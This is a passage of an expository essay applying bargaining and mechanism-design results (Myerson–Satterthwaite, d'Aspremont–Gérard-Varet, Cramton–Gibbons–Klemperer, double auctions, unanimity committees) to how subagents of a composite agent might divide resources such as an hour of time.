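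When one subagent owns both complementary hours, the hours trade as a single package and the original impossibility result applies. When each subagent owns one of two substitute hours, each must receive enough to give up its own, but the other has less use for a second hour. The remaining case where efficient bargaining is possible requires an owner who may be worse off with both hours than with one. Figueroa and Skreta are thinking of assets with unavoidable costs, such as patents with maintenance fees, and they note that the result fails if the owner can discard an asset for free, as a subagent can if it is able to leave an hour unused.

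The pattern changes if the two hours are interchangeable, so that each subagent's type is a single number. Efficient trade is then never possible when one subagent owns both hours, but is sometimes possible when each owns one, whether the hours are complements or substitutes. An agent that faces many similar decisions can also ration how often each subagent may claim to care strongly.

### Rules instead of a weighted sum

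A standard account of how expected utility maximisers should combine into a group involves no payments. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under plausible assumptions, a group that maximises expected utility must have a utility function that is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that this is a poor model of a coalition.

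In Ngo's example, two agents each have utility proportional to the amount of cake they get. Maximising a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to the agent with the higher weight. If the weights are equal, the sum is the same whoever gets the cake. The agents could toss a coin, but an expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes, and the loser would have good reason to back out. Similarly, maximising a weighted sum would select Garratt and Pycia's lottery only if the sum were the same whether A or B won.

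Ngo's second objection is that agents can generally learn one another's utilities only by asking, and the answers may be lies. If the hour goes to whoever reports the higher value, with no payment, A and B will both report 1. Ngo therefore proposes that a coalition of maximisers should be an incentive-compatible decision procedure. The members would bargain over the procedure instead of outcomes because they cannot foresee every situation they will face.

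Several of the candidates are simple:

- **Divided responsibilities.** Each subagent decides matters of one type. Nobody has to report anything, but the subagents miss exchanges across the boundary, such as the one that gave A tomorrow's hour for a chance of today's.
- **A random decider.** The agent draws the subagent that will make each decision. This is also proof against lies, but in the hour example it yields only the 0.5 that any rule without payments yields.
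- **Voting between two options.** Each subagent does best by voting for the option it prefers. But a vote doesn't show how much a subagent cares, so a nearly indifferent majority can overrule a minority with a great deal at stake.

Ngo's best-known example of such a procedure is cake-cutting, in which one party cuts and the other chooses. The cutter can guarantee itself half the value by making two pieces that it values equally, but it can do better if it knows the other party's preferences. Suppose A and B are dividing two hours. A values the first at 0.8 and the second at 0.2, and knows that B's values are the reverse. If A cuts between the hours, B will choose the second and leave A the first, which A values at 0.8. A's best cut therefore depends on what it believes about B.

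For conflicts over values, Ngo favours a form of voting in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Two subagents with different favourites can then gain by both voting for a compromise. Ngo acknowledges that subagents have a reason to start from extreme positions to win larger concessions, as A and B did when they haggled over the price of the hour.

### Auctions for the right to act

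Ngo suggests choosing actions through an auction borrowed from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). The paper is about agents that face a long series of decisions and cannot work out every consequence. Such an agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. In the paper's construction, the hypothesis with the highest bid wins, and its bid can't exceed its wealth. The agent follows the winner's recommendation, and the winner pays what it promised and receives the actual reward.

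A hypothesis that promises 0.8 and delivers 0.6 loses 0.2 each time it wins, until it can no longer afford to bid so high. The agent also hands out allowances to give every hypothesis repeated chances. In round *n*, for example, hypothesis *i* might receive 1/(*n i*²). The total for each round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option reliably yields at least a certain reward, and the agent can identify that option with little enough computation, the agent comes to earn at least that much on average.

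Wealth here is a real internal currency that buys control over decisions, but the auction relies on a single reward that the whole agent can observe. The hypotheses make different predictions about which action will produce the most reward, so their disagreement is about facts. If A and B want different things, there is no common reward to pay the winner, and only B can check whether the hour was worth 0.6 to B. Ngo makes a similar distinction, leaving conflicts over values to voting because there is no feedback signal to test values against.

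Strategic bidding is another difficulty. Ngo reasons that a rational subagent will never bid more than the reward it expects, but one reader replied that it might do so to mislead the others and profit later. A subagent also has a reason to bid too little, because if it expects 0.6 and bids 0.6, it only breaks even. If it bids 0.5 instead, a rival that expects 0.55 can win with 0.52, and the agent follows the worse plan. Oesterheld and colleagues' hypotheses don't bid strategically, and the agent considers so many of them that if one promises too little, another can recommend the same action and promise slightly more. A composite agent with two or three subagents lacks this competition.

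### The case for merging anyway

One critic replied to Ngo that two merging AI systems should reach the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes for which no alternative is better for both. If a merger fell short of the frontier, both systems would prefer a different one. The mergers on the frontier are exactly those that maximise a weighted sum of the two utilities, with a coin toss to choose among tied outcomes where the frontier is flat.

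Ngo answered that the parties can build only some of these mergers. One of them could take full control and promise to give weight to the other's interests, but once in control it would have no reason to keep that promise. The critic's argument also assumes that the parties know each other's preferences, because they cannot find the frontier without knowing both utility functions.

A weaker version of the argument holds when values are hidden. Suppose A and B consider only rules under which both would take part and report their values honestly. If they choose a rule that no other such rule improves on for both before they learn their values, it maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. But their choices under that rule need not maximise a weighted sum of their actual values. In the hour example with money, the best rule transfers the hour only when *b* exceeds *a* by at least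 1/4, and no fixed weights on *a* and *b* would reproduce that. Another reader suggested that the systems could prove to each other what source code they run, so that their preferences would be known rather than assumed to be known.

Another reply defends the weighted sum in the cake example. An agent whose utility is proportional to cake should trade a guaranteed amount of cake for a 50% chance of slightly more than twice that amount. Suppose a shared budget buys 20 cakes for whichever agent is cheaper to supply or 10 for the other, and each agent is equally likely to be the cheaper one. Splitting the budget evenly gives each agent 10 cakes or 5, an average of 7.5. Spending it all on the cheaper agent gives each agent 20 cakes or none, an average of 10, so both should prefer the merger that is indifferent to who eats the cake.

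This reply requires the agents to see which of them is cheaper to supply, but not to discover each other's tastes, which the example stipulates. Ngo objected that the deal encourages deception about those costs, and that an agent will want to leave once it learns it will get no cake. The critic who made the reply was more sympathetic to objections based on imperfect information. The gamble is attractive only to agents that commit to it before either knows which of them will be cheaper.

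## Agreements made before values are known, and shared ownership

Timing matters as much for the hour as for the cake merger. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that A and B can refuse to take part after they learn their own values. If they can bind themselves before then, they can always give the hour to whoever values it more, without a subsidy. The theorem also assumes that A owns the whole hour. If they share ownership, they can often bargain efficiently even when both can refuse after learning their values.

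### Paying for the expected effect on the other

Vickrey's rules require an outsider to add *b* − *a* to every trade. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet do without the outsider by basing each party's payment on the average effect of its report on the others. Economists call this the expected-externality mechanism.

Suppose A reports *a*. B gets the hour only if *b* is higher, so A's report leaves B with an expected value of (1 − *a*²)/2, and B pays A this amount. B's report leaves A with an expected value of (1 − *b*²)/2, and A pays B that amount. The two payments partly cancel, and B's net payment to A is

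(*b*² − *a*²)/2 + *k*,

where *k* is a fixed sum that they settle in advance.

An A that reports *r* keeps the hour with probability *r*, which is worth *ar* to it, and the report lowers the payment it receives by *r*²/2. The difference, *ar* − *r*²/2, is largest when *r* equals *a*, so A does best by reporting honestly if B does, and the same is true for B. The hour always goes to the subagent with the higher value, and the payments balance because each receives what the other pays. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove that the construction works for any number of parties and a wide range of decisions, as long as types are independent.

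With *k* at 1/4, A and B each expect to gain 1/12 before they learn their values, which together is the full first-best gain of 1/6. But either can still lose in a particular case. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.6, B gets the hour for 0.35, which is less than it was worth to A. If the values are reversed, A keeps the hour, and B pays A 0.15 and gets nothing in return.

Once A knows its value, it expects to gain (1 − *a*)²/2 − 1/3 + *k* from the mechanism, and B expects *b*²/2 + 1/6 − *k*. With *k* at 1/4, A regrets joining if its value is above about 0.59, and B does if its value is below about 0.41. These are the same types that would have refused to pay an outsider an entry fee of 1/12. At least one of the two subagents would want to leave about 65% of the time. Changing *k* only shifts the regret from one to the other. A with a value of 1 stays only if *k* is at least 1/3, and B with a value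 of 0 stays only if *k* is at most 1/6. The gap of 1/6 equals the amount an outsider would have to pay in.

The d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet mechanism does not contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, because it guarantees no type a minimum payoff (Holmstrom 2016, *Lecture Slides*).

Unlike Vickrey's rules, the mechanism also depends on the prior. Suppose the payments assume that *b* is uniform, but A believes that B's value is the higher of two uniform draws. If A reports *r*, it expects to keep the hour with probability *r*² but still pays *r*²/2, so it wants to maximise (*a* − 1/2)*r*². It reports 1 if its value is above 1/2 and 0 if its value is below, so the outcome is no longer efficient. Holmstrom adds that even with the right prior, the mechanism may have other equilibria.

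Two subagents that share a prior and can commit before they learn their values can adopt the expected-externality mechanism. They will then always choose the outcome with the larger total value, as a single agent that maximised the sum of their utilities would. This supports the view that such subagents will use contracts to capture every gain they would otherwise waste. John and David also signed their pizza contract before any offers arrived.

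### Owning the hour together

*Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) is about partners who each own a share of something that only one of them can end up with. Each partner knows how much it values the whole thing and may refuse to deal. For A and B, a share could be a fraction of the hour or a chance of getting all of it.

Suppose a subagent owns a share *r* of the hour and values the whole hour at *v*. Any efficient rule gives it the hour with probability *v*. For it to report honestly, its expected payoff must be *u* + *v*²/2, where *u* is the payoff of a type with value 0. Without a deal, its payoff would be *rv*. The gain from joining, *u* + *v*²/2 − *rv*, is smallest when *v* equals *r*.

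The most reluctant type is therefore the one whose chance of getting the hour equals the share it already has. Cramton and colleagues explain that this type expects to be neither a buyer nor a seller on average. It has no reason to overstate or understate its value, so nobody has to pay it to be honest. When A owned everything, the most reluctant type of A was the one that valued the hour at 1.

The type at *v* = *r* joins only if *u* is at least *r*²/2. The hour is worth 2/3 on average to whoever values it more. The *v*²/2 terms take 1/6 of this for each subagent, which leaves 1/3 for the two *u*'s. An efficient deal is therefore possible if and only if

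*r*_A² + *r*_B² ≤ 2/3.

Each share must lie between about 0.21 and 0.79. If A owns the whole hour, the two *u*'s must add up to at least 1/2, but only 1/3 is available, so there is again a deficit of 1/6.

For *n* owners with uniform values, the condition becomes Σ *r*ᵢ^(*n*/(*n*−1)) ≤ *n*/(*n* + 1). Cramton and colleagues also prove that equal shares permit an efficient deal, and sole ownership rules one out, whatever distribution the owners' values share. Any other division permits one for some distributions.

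Equal owners can use a simple auction. Both submit sealed bids for the whole hour, and the higher bidder takes it and pays the other owner half the average of the two bids. In equilibrium, a subagent with value *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 1/6. If A values the hour at 0.4 and B values it at 0.6, they bid about 0.43 and 0.57, and B pays 0.25 for A's half, which is worth 0.2 to A and 0.3 to B.

The subagents still misstate their values in these bids. When A owned the hour, it asked for 2*a*/3 + 1/4 and B offered 2*b*/3 + 1/12, and the difference between 1/4 and 1/12 prevented trades. As equal owners, both add 1/6, because each may turn out to be either the buyer or the seller. They distort their bids in the same way, so the one with the higher value always bids higher.

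The auction doesn't depend on ownership shares, so a subagent with more than about 58% of the hour may refuse to join. A payment before the bidding can fix this. If A owns 70%, a payment of 0.1 from B is enough to make every type of both subagents willing to join. But a suitable payment depends on the distribution of values, and Cramton and colleagues find this disappointing because whoever designs the rules may not know that distribution.

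Many partnership agreements use a different rule, in which one partner names a price and the other decides whether to buy or sell at it. Cramton and colleagues note that this isn't fully efficient, because the first partner won't name its true value. In the hour example with equal shares, a subagent with value *v* names a price of *v*/2 + 1/4 for the whole hour, and the pair still gets about 94% of the first-best gain.

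If each share is a chance of winning the hour in a draw, A and B have to bargain before the draw to get an efficient result. If they toss a coin for the hour and then negotiate, the winner is a sole owner, so the hour is worth 0.641 on average under the best rules, compared with 0.667 if they hold the auction first. Cramton and colleagues discuss a lottery that the US Federal Communications Commission proposed for awarding mobile-phone licences. They argue that the applicants would have done better to join forces, win the lottery for certain and then auction the licence among themselves, even if the commission let winners resell.

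### Choosing what happens if talks fail

Equal shares suit A and B because each is equally likely to value the hour more. Segal and Whinston (2011), in *A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)*, extend the idea to other decisions. Their default, which applies if a party refuses, is an outcome drawn at random with the same probabilities as under the efficient rule.

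Nobody then has a reason to refuse. A party could always join and report a type drawn at random from the prior. It would face the same odds as under the default, and its payments would average zero if the rules set the fixed sums to make them do so. Reporting honestly is at least as good as reporting at random, so joining is at least as good as refusing, whatever the party's type.

The right shares therefore depend on the distributions. Suppose A's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and B's is the highest of five such draws. B is the right owner five times out of six. The subsidy that would make full efficiency possible varies with B's share:

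| B's share of the hour | Smallest subsidy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| 1/2 | 0.012 |
| 5/6 | None needed |
| All | 0.024 |

Equal shares narrowly fail here, so an equal division is not always efficient. Giving B everything comes much closer to working than giving A everything. Segal and Whinston, in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, show that if the hour must have a single owner, the subsidy is smallest when the subagent with the higher average value owns it. That subagent is also the best owner if the two cannot bargain at all.

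They trace the impossibility to types for which the default is already efficient, whatever the other party's type. If A owns the hour, an A that values it at 1 should always keep it, and a B that values it at 0 should never get it. Such types lose nothing by refusing to trade, and other types can gain by imitating them. If each party owns half the hour, there are no such types, because no type should always end up with half.

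The default could also be an option that lets B take the hour from A at a fixed price without A's consent, as a factory might be free to pollute if it pays damages. Full efficiency is still impossible, but the option can reduce the unavoidable loss. With uniform values, the best price is 1/2, the average value of the hour to A, and the loss falls from 0.026 to about 0.007. In an earlier draft, Segal and Whinston (2013) derive the best unsubsidised rules for the uniform case.

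Weak options increase the loss. With an option at 0.9, the loss is 0.031, more than if B had no rights at all, and Segal and Whinston prove that options close to either extreme have this effect for all distributions. B seldom uses an option at 0.9, so the default is hardly more efficient than before. But an A with a low value could now receive 0.9 if B does use it, so it demands more to give up that prospect. Small shares don't have this drawback. If B owned 10% of the hour, the loss would be at most 0.014, because A and B could randomise between the best rules for sole ownership and those for a 79% share.

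### When one subagent knows more about the hour

All these results change if one subagent's private information affects what the hour is worth to the other. Suppose only A knows the hour's quality *q*, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The hour is worth *q* to A and *q* + 0.2 to B, so B should always have it. If B always gets the hour, the expected price cannot depend on the quality A reports, because A would then report whichever quality brought the highest price. If A knows *q* is close to 1, it will not sell for less than about 1. But B knows only that the hour is worth 0.7 to it on average, and will not pay more than that.

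Whether A owns the whole hour or a tenth of it makes no difference here, because a smaller share reduces what A asks and what B will pay in the same proportion. Moldovanu's *How to Dissolve a Partnership* surveys research on interdependent values and finds that unequal information becomes a major obstacle, whereas with private values the main obstacle is unequal ownership. Segal and Whinston's random default covers only some kinds of interdependence.

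An agreement made before A learns the quality still works, because the hour is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.7 to B on average, and any price between the two suits both. Subagents that divide control equally but specialise in different facts may therefore have a greater need to commit early than those that differ only in their tastes.

### What "before" means inside an agent

A subagent will sign the expected-externality agreement willingly only if it does not yet know whether the hour will matter to it. The part of a person that cares about work could realistically be in this position about an hour next Thursday, because it existed before Thursday's deadlines did and can expect to need the hour in some weeks and not in others.

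A subagent with a fixed taste never has a moment before it knows its value. If every hour is worth 0.9 to A, then A expects to lose about 0.08 each time it uses the mechanism with *k* at 1/4. It would be odd to say that A agreed to this before it knew its type, because wanting the hour that much may be part of what makes it A. We can assess the rule by imagining an earlier A that might equally have valued the hour at 0.1, but an imagined A can't agree to anything.

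Even slight knowledge of their own values can prevent the subagents from agreeing. Suppose A and B have each learned only whether their own value is above or below 0.5. If A's value is above 0.5, A joins only if *k* is at least 0.29, and if B's value is below 0.5, B joins only if *k* is at most 0.21, so no fixed sum satisfies both. Whatever builds the agent, such as a training process, could impose the rule before the subagents differ, but then they would not have reached it by bargaining.

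The agreement also has to bind a subagent after it learns its value. If A signed on Sunday and finds on Thursday that the hour is worth 0.9 to it, it would rather withdraw. It can't if the agent carries out the rule automatically. If A still controls the hour, the agreement holds only if A cares about keeping its word or expects to need B's cooperation again.

A has an even weaker reason to keep an agreement that it never made but would have made. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything, so A would give up the hour whenever the rule required it. But A would favor that plan only if it cared about what it would have received if its value had been 0.1. A subagent that wants to finish this particular report gains nothing from a situation in which the report didn't matter.

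The rest of the agent has to keep its word too. In Holmstrom's example of airport security, travellers would admit to carrying drugs if the agency could commit to ignoring any amount its checks would have missed, but it cannot, so they stay silent. Similarly, a subagent that reports a value of 0.9 has to trust that the others won't use this against it in a later bargain.

### Vetoes, turns and equal say

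If subagents cannot commit before they know their values, the default determines how well they can do. For the hour, with uniform values:

| If A and B do not agree | Average value of the hour without bargaining | With the best bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps it | 0.5 | 0.641 |
| They trade at 1/2 if both consent | 0.625 | 0.641 |
| B may take it for 1/2 | 0.625 | 0.660 |
| A coin toss decides | 0.5 | 0.667 |
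| Nobody uses it | 0 | 0.667 |

The effect of a veto depends on what it blocks. A veto on change protects whoever the current arrangement favours, so it works like sole ownership. Segal and Whinston show in their draft that offering a fixed price that both sides must accept doesn't raise the limit on what they can achieve by bargaining, because an A whose value is 1 and a B whose value is 0 can still refuse without losing anything.

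A veto on any use of the hour has the opposite effect. If A and B must agree before either can use it, even the most reluctant type has nothing to lose by joining, and the equal owners' auction works for everyone. But if talks break down for some other reason, the hour is wasted. An agent that often has to act before its parts can negotiate might do better with the option at 1/2, which provides a much better fallback and gives up less than 0.01 of the value that the best bargaining could secure.

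Taking turns, with A getting today's hour and B tomorrow's, amounts to equal ownership only if each subagent values the two hours equally. Each then owns half of a two-hour block, and they can use the auction to decide who gets both hours. If the values of the two hours are independent, A may badly need today's hour and have no use for tomorrow's, while B may be in the reverse position. Because neither would gain from a trade and other types can imitate them, full efficiency is again impossible without a subsidy.

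Equal say between two subagents could mean that each has a 50% chance of deciding, or that each has a veto. In the first case, they can bargain efficiently as long as they do so before the agent randomly picks who decides. If the agent allows offers only after picking, the subagents bargain as owner and buyer instead of as equal partners.

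## What happens as the number of subagents grows

Whether adding subagents makes bargaining more efficient depends on what they bargain over. If they trade things that each can use separately, such as hours or units of computation, competition quickly removes almost all of the loss from private information as their number grows. If they must agree on one action for the whole agent, and any of them can veto a change, the loss grows until hardly any worthwhile change goes ahead.

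### Many owners and many claimants

Suppose *m* subagents each control an hour and *m* others each want one, with all values independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In a *double auction*, everyone reports a value at the same time, the *m* highest reports get the hours, and every trade is at the same price. *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) analyses a version in which the price is the lowest report that still gets an hour. An owner that sells has reported less than this, so its report never sets the price it receives, and it does best by reporting its true value.

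A claimant's bid can set the price, so claimants bid less than their values. Suppose a claimant with value *v* raises its bid from *b* by a tiny amount Δ. With probability *g*Δ this wins it an hour it would have missed, for a gain of *v* − *b*. With probability *M* its own bid was setting the price, and it pays Δ more. The best bid balances the two, so *v* − *b* equals *M*/*g*. Satterthwaite and Williams work this ratio out for a claimant that expects everyone else to be honest, and with uniform values it is *b*/*m*. The best bid is therefore

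*b* = *mv*/(*m* + 1),

which is also the equilibrium bid. A claimant with a value of 0.6 bids 0.3 if there is one subagent on each side, 0.4 if there are two and about 0.55 if there are ten.

If the price lies between the lowest winning report and the highest losing one, owners misreport as well. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, prove that misreports still shrink at least as fast as 1/*m*, and the lost share of the gain at least as fast as 1/*m*². The loss shrinks faster because the auction misses only trades between parties whose values are close together. The number of missed trades stays roughly constant as the market grows, and each is worth only about 1/*m*, so the total lost is about 1/*m*, while the total gain grows in proportion to *m*.

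Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989), in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, computed the loss under the best unsubsidised mechanism for uniform values. The table compares it with the losses under the double auction and a fixed price of 1/2:

| Subagents on each side | Best mechanism | Double auction | Fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 7.4% | 21.9% |
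| 4 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 16.1% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 12.6% |

Adding a second subagent to each side removes almost two thirds of the unavoidable loss. The loss under a fixed price shrinks much more slowly, because the number of subagents willing to buy at that price rarely equals the number willing to sell. Some subagents on the larger side then can't trade, and since they are chosen at random, a subagent with a lot to gain is as likely to be excluded as one with little. The working-paper version of *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* puts this loss at the order of 1/√*m*.

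Larger markets also ease some other problems of two-person bargaining. The equilibria in which bids change in steps disappear once there are at least two traders on each side, although traders can still get stuck with nobody making a serious offer. Satterthwaite and Williams add that limits on reasoning should matter little in a large market, since a trader's best bid is close to their true value. Traders also have less need to commit to not reopening the market, because few gains from trade remain when it closes.

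Some loss remains at any size if all values are uniform over the same range. Garratt and Pycia note that other researchers have extended the impossibility to symmetric markets with many traders, but that having several buyers can allow full efficiency in some asymmetric markets. Suppose A's value for its hour is uniform between 0 and 0.5, and each claimant's is uniform between 0 and 1. Full efficiency needs a subsidy of 0.167 with one claimant and 0.063 with two. With three it needs none, because the runner-up's bid usually keeps the price high enough to cover A's rent.

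### Giving up one trade to keep everyone honest

*A dominant strategy double auction* (McAfee, 1992) describes a rule under which each trader does best by reporting their value honestly, whatever the others do. The rule ranks owners from the lowest value up and claimants from the highest value down, then pairs them off in that order. Suppose the owners' values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.95, and the claimants' are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.35. The first three pairs could gain by trading.

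The rule first tries the midpoint of the fourth pair's values as a price. Here the midpoint is 0.65, which the third claimant would refuse, so the rule cancels the third trade and uses the third pair's values as prices. The first two claimants pay 0.6 each, and the first two owners receive 0.4 each. If the fourth pair's values had been 0.8 and 0.2, the midpoint would have been 0.5, and all three pairs would have traded at that price. In both cases the prices come from subagents that don't trade, so no trader can improve its own price by lying.

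If *k* trades are worthwhile, the rule loses at most the least valuable one, which accounts for at most 1/*k* of the total gain. The rule needs no prior, which helps when subagents know little about one another. If only one trade is worthwhile, the rule may cancel it, so no gain is guaranteed.

The two prices also leave a surplus. In the example, the trades produce a gain of 1.2 out of a possible 1.4, but 0.4 of that gain goes to whoever runs the auction. *SBBA* (Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann, 2016) shows that this surplus can be almost the whole gain, and proposes a rule with a single price. In the example, the two highest claimants would each pay 0.6, and a random draw would choose which two of the three owners asking the least get to sell. The expected gain falls to about 1.07, but the traders keep all of it, compared with 0.8 under McAfee's rule.

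Subagents that share computation would each trade many units. Another paper by Segal-Halevi and colleagues gives an unsubsidised auction for this case, in which traders do best by bidding honestly. It also approaches full efficiency in large markets. The auction requires each extra unit to be worth no more to a trader than the one before, so it does not cover a subagent that needs a whole block of computation to finish anything.

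### One decision for everybody

A person can't stay at the desk and go for a walk at the same time, so the whole agent's choice affects every subagent, including those that dislike it. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study yes-or-no decisions that require everyone's agreement. They prove that when types are independent, and under very mild conditions, the probability that the group agrees to a worthwhile change falls to zero as the group grows.

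Suppose the agent is at its desk, and each of its *n* subagents would gain an amount between −1 and 2 from a walk. The amounts are private, independent and uniformly distributed, so the average is 0.5. Subagents that gain can compensate those that lose, but any subagent can veto the walk.

The accounting is the same as for the hour. If the subagents gain an average of *x* from a walk, it requires rents averaging 2 − *x* per subagent. An unsubsidised rule must cover these rents from the gains, so it can allow walks only if *x* averages at least 1 across the occasions when the agent goes. This is often possible with two subagents, but with twenty, *x* is nearly always close to 0.5, so the rule can rarely allow a walk.

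| Subagents | Chance that a walk benefits the group | Chance of a walk under the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 78% | 50% |
| 3 | 83% | 39% |
| 5 | 90% | 24% |
| 10 | 97% | 8% |
| 20 | Over 99% | About 1% |

A subagent that would gain 0.5 from a walk might claim that it would lose 1 and ask for compensation. This is risky in a pair because the lie may well prevent the walk, but in a group of twenty, one report seldom changes the decision, so there is almost no risk in lying. If the agent went for a walk regardless of the reports, every subagent could claim the largest possible loss, and the group would have to pay each of them 1 with nobody left to provide the money.

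One report has little influence in a large market, just as in a large committee. In the market this encourages honesty, because a claimant that can't move the price gains nothing by lying. In the committee, a subagent's compensation still depends on its report, so it can gain a lot by lying while risking little.

Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which the chance of agreement goes to zero as the number of subagents grows, even though it is common knowledge that the change is worthwhile for the group. The subagents may agree on the total gain but still hide how much of it each would receive. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, point to American oil fields, where owners generally agreed that it was efficient to run each field as a single unit. Libecap and Wiggins found that as late as 1975, more than a century after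 the first discovery of oil, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were not completely unified.

These results hold only if some types would lose from the change. The inefficiency therefore comes from vetoes that protect an existing arrangement, like the pizza committee's, rather than from vetoes on doing anything at all.

Removing the veto helps more as the group grows. Ten subagents that always went for a walk would be wrong only 3% of the time, and they wouldn't have to ask one another anything. They would all accept this rule before learning their values, but afterwards about a third of them would be worse off under it. Lehrer and Neeman find, in a much more general setting, that a group's decision must become almost independent of what its members want as the group grows, so it either keeps things as they are or overrides somebody.

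A milder reform keeps the veto but lets members vote no without using it. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, argue that letting a majority decide unless somebody vetoes is better for everyone than the usual unanimity rules. This should help subagents that are unsure of the facts, but one that wants compensation can still threaten a veto.

### Trade between groups

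Subagents may also form coalitions that bargain with each other. Xu, Zhang and Conitzer (2023), in *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups*, consider an amateur soccer club that wants to buy the use of a field from another club. If they agree, every member of the buying club can use the field and pays the same fee increase, while every member of the selling club loses the use of it and gets the same fee reduction as the club's other members.

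Xu and colleagues find that if the buyers value the field more on average than the other group does, the clubs can get as close to full efficiency as they like by having enough members. If the buyers don't, no honest mechanism can do this in general. Less is at stake in that case, because the possible gain grows no faster than the square root of the number of members, instead of in proportion to it.

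They also prove that an honest mechanism without randomness must work as a vote. When everything the buyers pay goes to the sellers, the price must be fixed in advance, and each member says only whether it would trade at that price. Extra votes in favour can never stop the trade. In the unfavourable case, even honest mechanisms that use randomness cannot guarantee any fixed share of the possible gain if the probability of trade varies smoothly with the reports.

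The favourable result is consistent with Mailath and Postlewaite's because Xu and colleagues let each group refuse a deal but don't let individual members refuse. Suppose the members of one coalition value the next hour at 0.6 on average, and those of an equally large coalition value it at 0.4. If the first coalition buys the hour from the second at a price of 0.5 per member, both gain about 0.1 per member, but a member of the first that values the hour at 0.2 loses 0.3. Two large coalitions inside an agent can therefore bargain well if each can bind its own members, but the earlier problem returns if every member keeps a veto.

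### Mixed cases and correlated values

Many internal bargains fall between a market and a committee. A market needs competition on both sides. Satterthwaite and Williams report an extension by Williams in which the bound on misreporting depends on the number of traders on the smaller side. Fifty subagents that want computation from two suppliers may therefore still face a lot of strategic behaviour.

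Bargaining can also fail as it does in a committee when subagents own their hours separately. Suppose B has a task that everyone knows is worth 0.8 per hour, and it needs the hours of all *n* owners. The owners' values for their hours are uniform between 0 and 1, so with many owners the average is close to 0.5 and the task is almost always worthwhile. But each owner can hold out as if its hour were worth 1, and the chance of a deal falls to zero as *n* grows. If B could use any half of the hours, the owners would have to compete, and a price slightly above 0.5 per hour would usually be enough. Adding subagents therefore makes a deal easier to reach if the others can go ahead without any particular one, but harder if every one is needed. An agent that can carry out several actions at once may avoid some of the conflicts that come from having a single body.

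All of these calculations assume independent values. A missed meal or an approaching deadline may affect many subagents at once, and such a common cause can reverse the result for committees. In *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998), residents decide whether to let a polluting plant operate. Each suffers a harm of 0 or 1, with a probability that depends on a shared hidden state. The cheapest way to keep them honest is to pay compensation only if every resident reports harm.

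Suppose there are ten residents and the probability of harm is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A harmed resident thinks there is an 18% chance that the other nine are harmed too, while an unharmed resident thinks the chance is only 1.8%. The payment is therefore worth much less to a liar than to a harmed resident. By Pesendorfer's formula, rents add 10% to the cost of compensation, whereas they would double it if each resident had an independent 50% chance of harm. As the number of residents grows, the extra cost disappears and the efficient decision becomes possible.

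The plan is awkward for subagents because most harmed residents receive nothing, while in the rare cases when all ten report harm, each may receive up to 5.5 times the harm it suffers. Someone must be able to cover those payments. Pesendorfer finds that if the plant's revenue must cover them every time, the chance that the plant operates stays above zero in large groups, but he does not show that the decision is fully efficient.

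In Lehrer and Neeman's model, bargaining fails even if a member's type reveals a lot about a few others, as long as it reveals almost nothing about the group as a whole. They assume that the rules treat everyone alike, arguing that tracking what each member knows about every other would be too complex in a large group. A designer who knew which subagents respond to the same events could write more specific rules.

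The effect of correlation on markets was an open question when Gresik and Satterthwaite wrote. In *Price Discovery* (2018), Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis later derived rates at which double auctions approach efficiency when traders' values are correlated, including cases where one trader's information affects what the good is worth to another.

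## Correlated information and bets that reveal it

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that A's value for the hour is independent of B's. This is doubtful inside an agent, because its subagents share inputs, memories and often their training. If their values are correlated, A's beliefs about B's value will depend on A's own value, and side bets can exploit this. Pesendorfer's plan, which compensates residents only if all ten report harm, is a bet of this kind.

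*Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) extended a 1985 result by the same authors. If bidders' values are suitably correlated, a seller that cannot see those values can earn as much on average as one that can. Economists call this full surplus extraction. The bidders keep none of the information rents that make efficient trade between A and B unaffordable.

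### A bet on the other's report

In Myerson's example, the hour is worth 0 to A if A is eager and 80 if A is reluctant. It is worth 100 to B if B is eager and 20 if B is reluctant. The two agents' types are independent.

Suppose instead that the types match 80% of the time, though each subagent is still equally likely to be eager or reluctant. Sunshine might have this effect, by making B want a walk and making desk work less attractive to A. Anyone who reports the low type, reluctance, must now take a bet. It wins *x* if the other also reports reluctance and loses 4*x* if the other reports eagerness. An honest reluctant subagent expects

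0.8*x* − 0.2 · 4*x* = 0,

while an eager one that pretends to be reluctant expects

0.2*x* − 0.8 · 4*x* = −3*x*.

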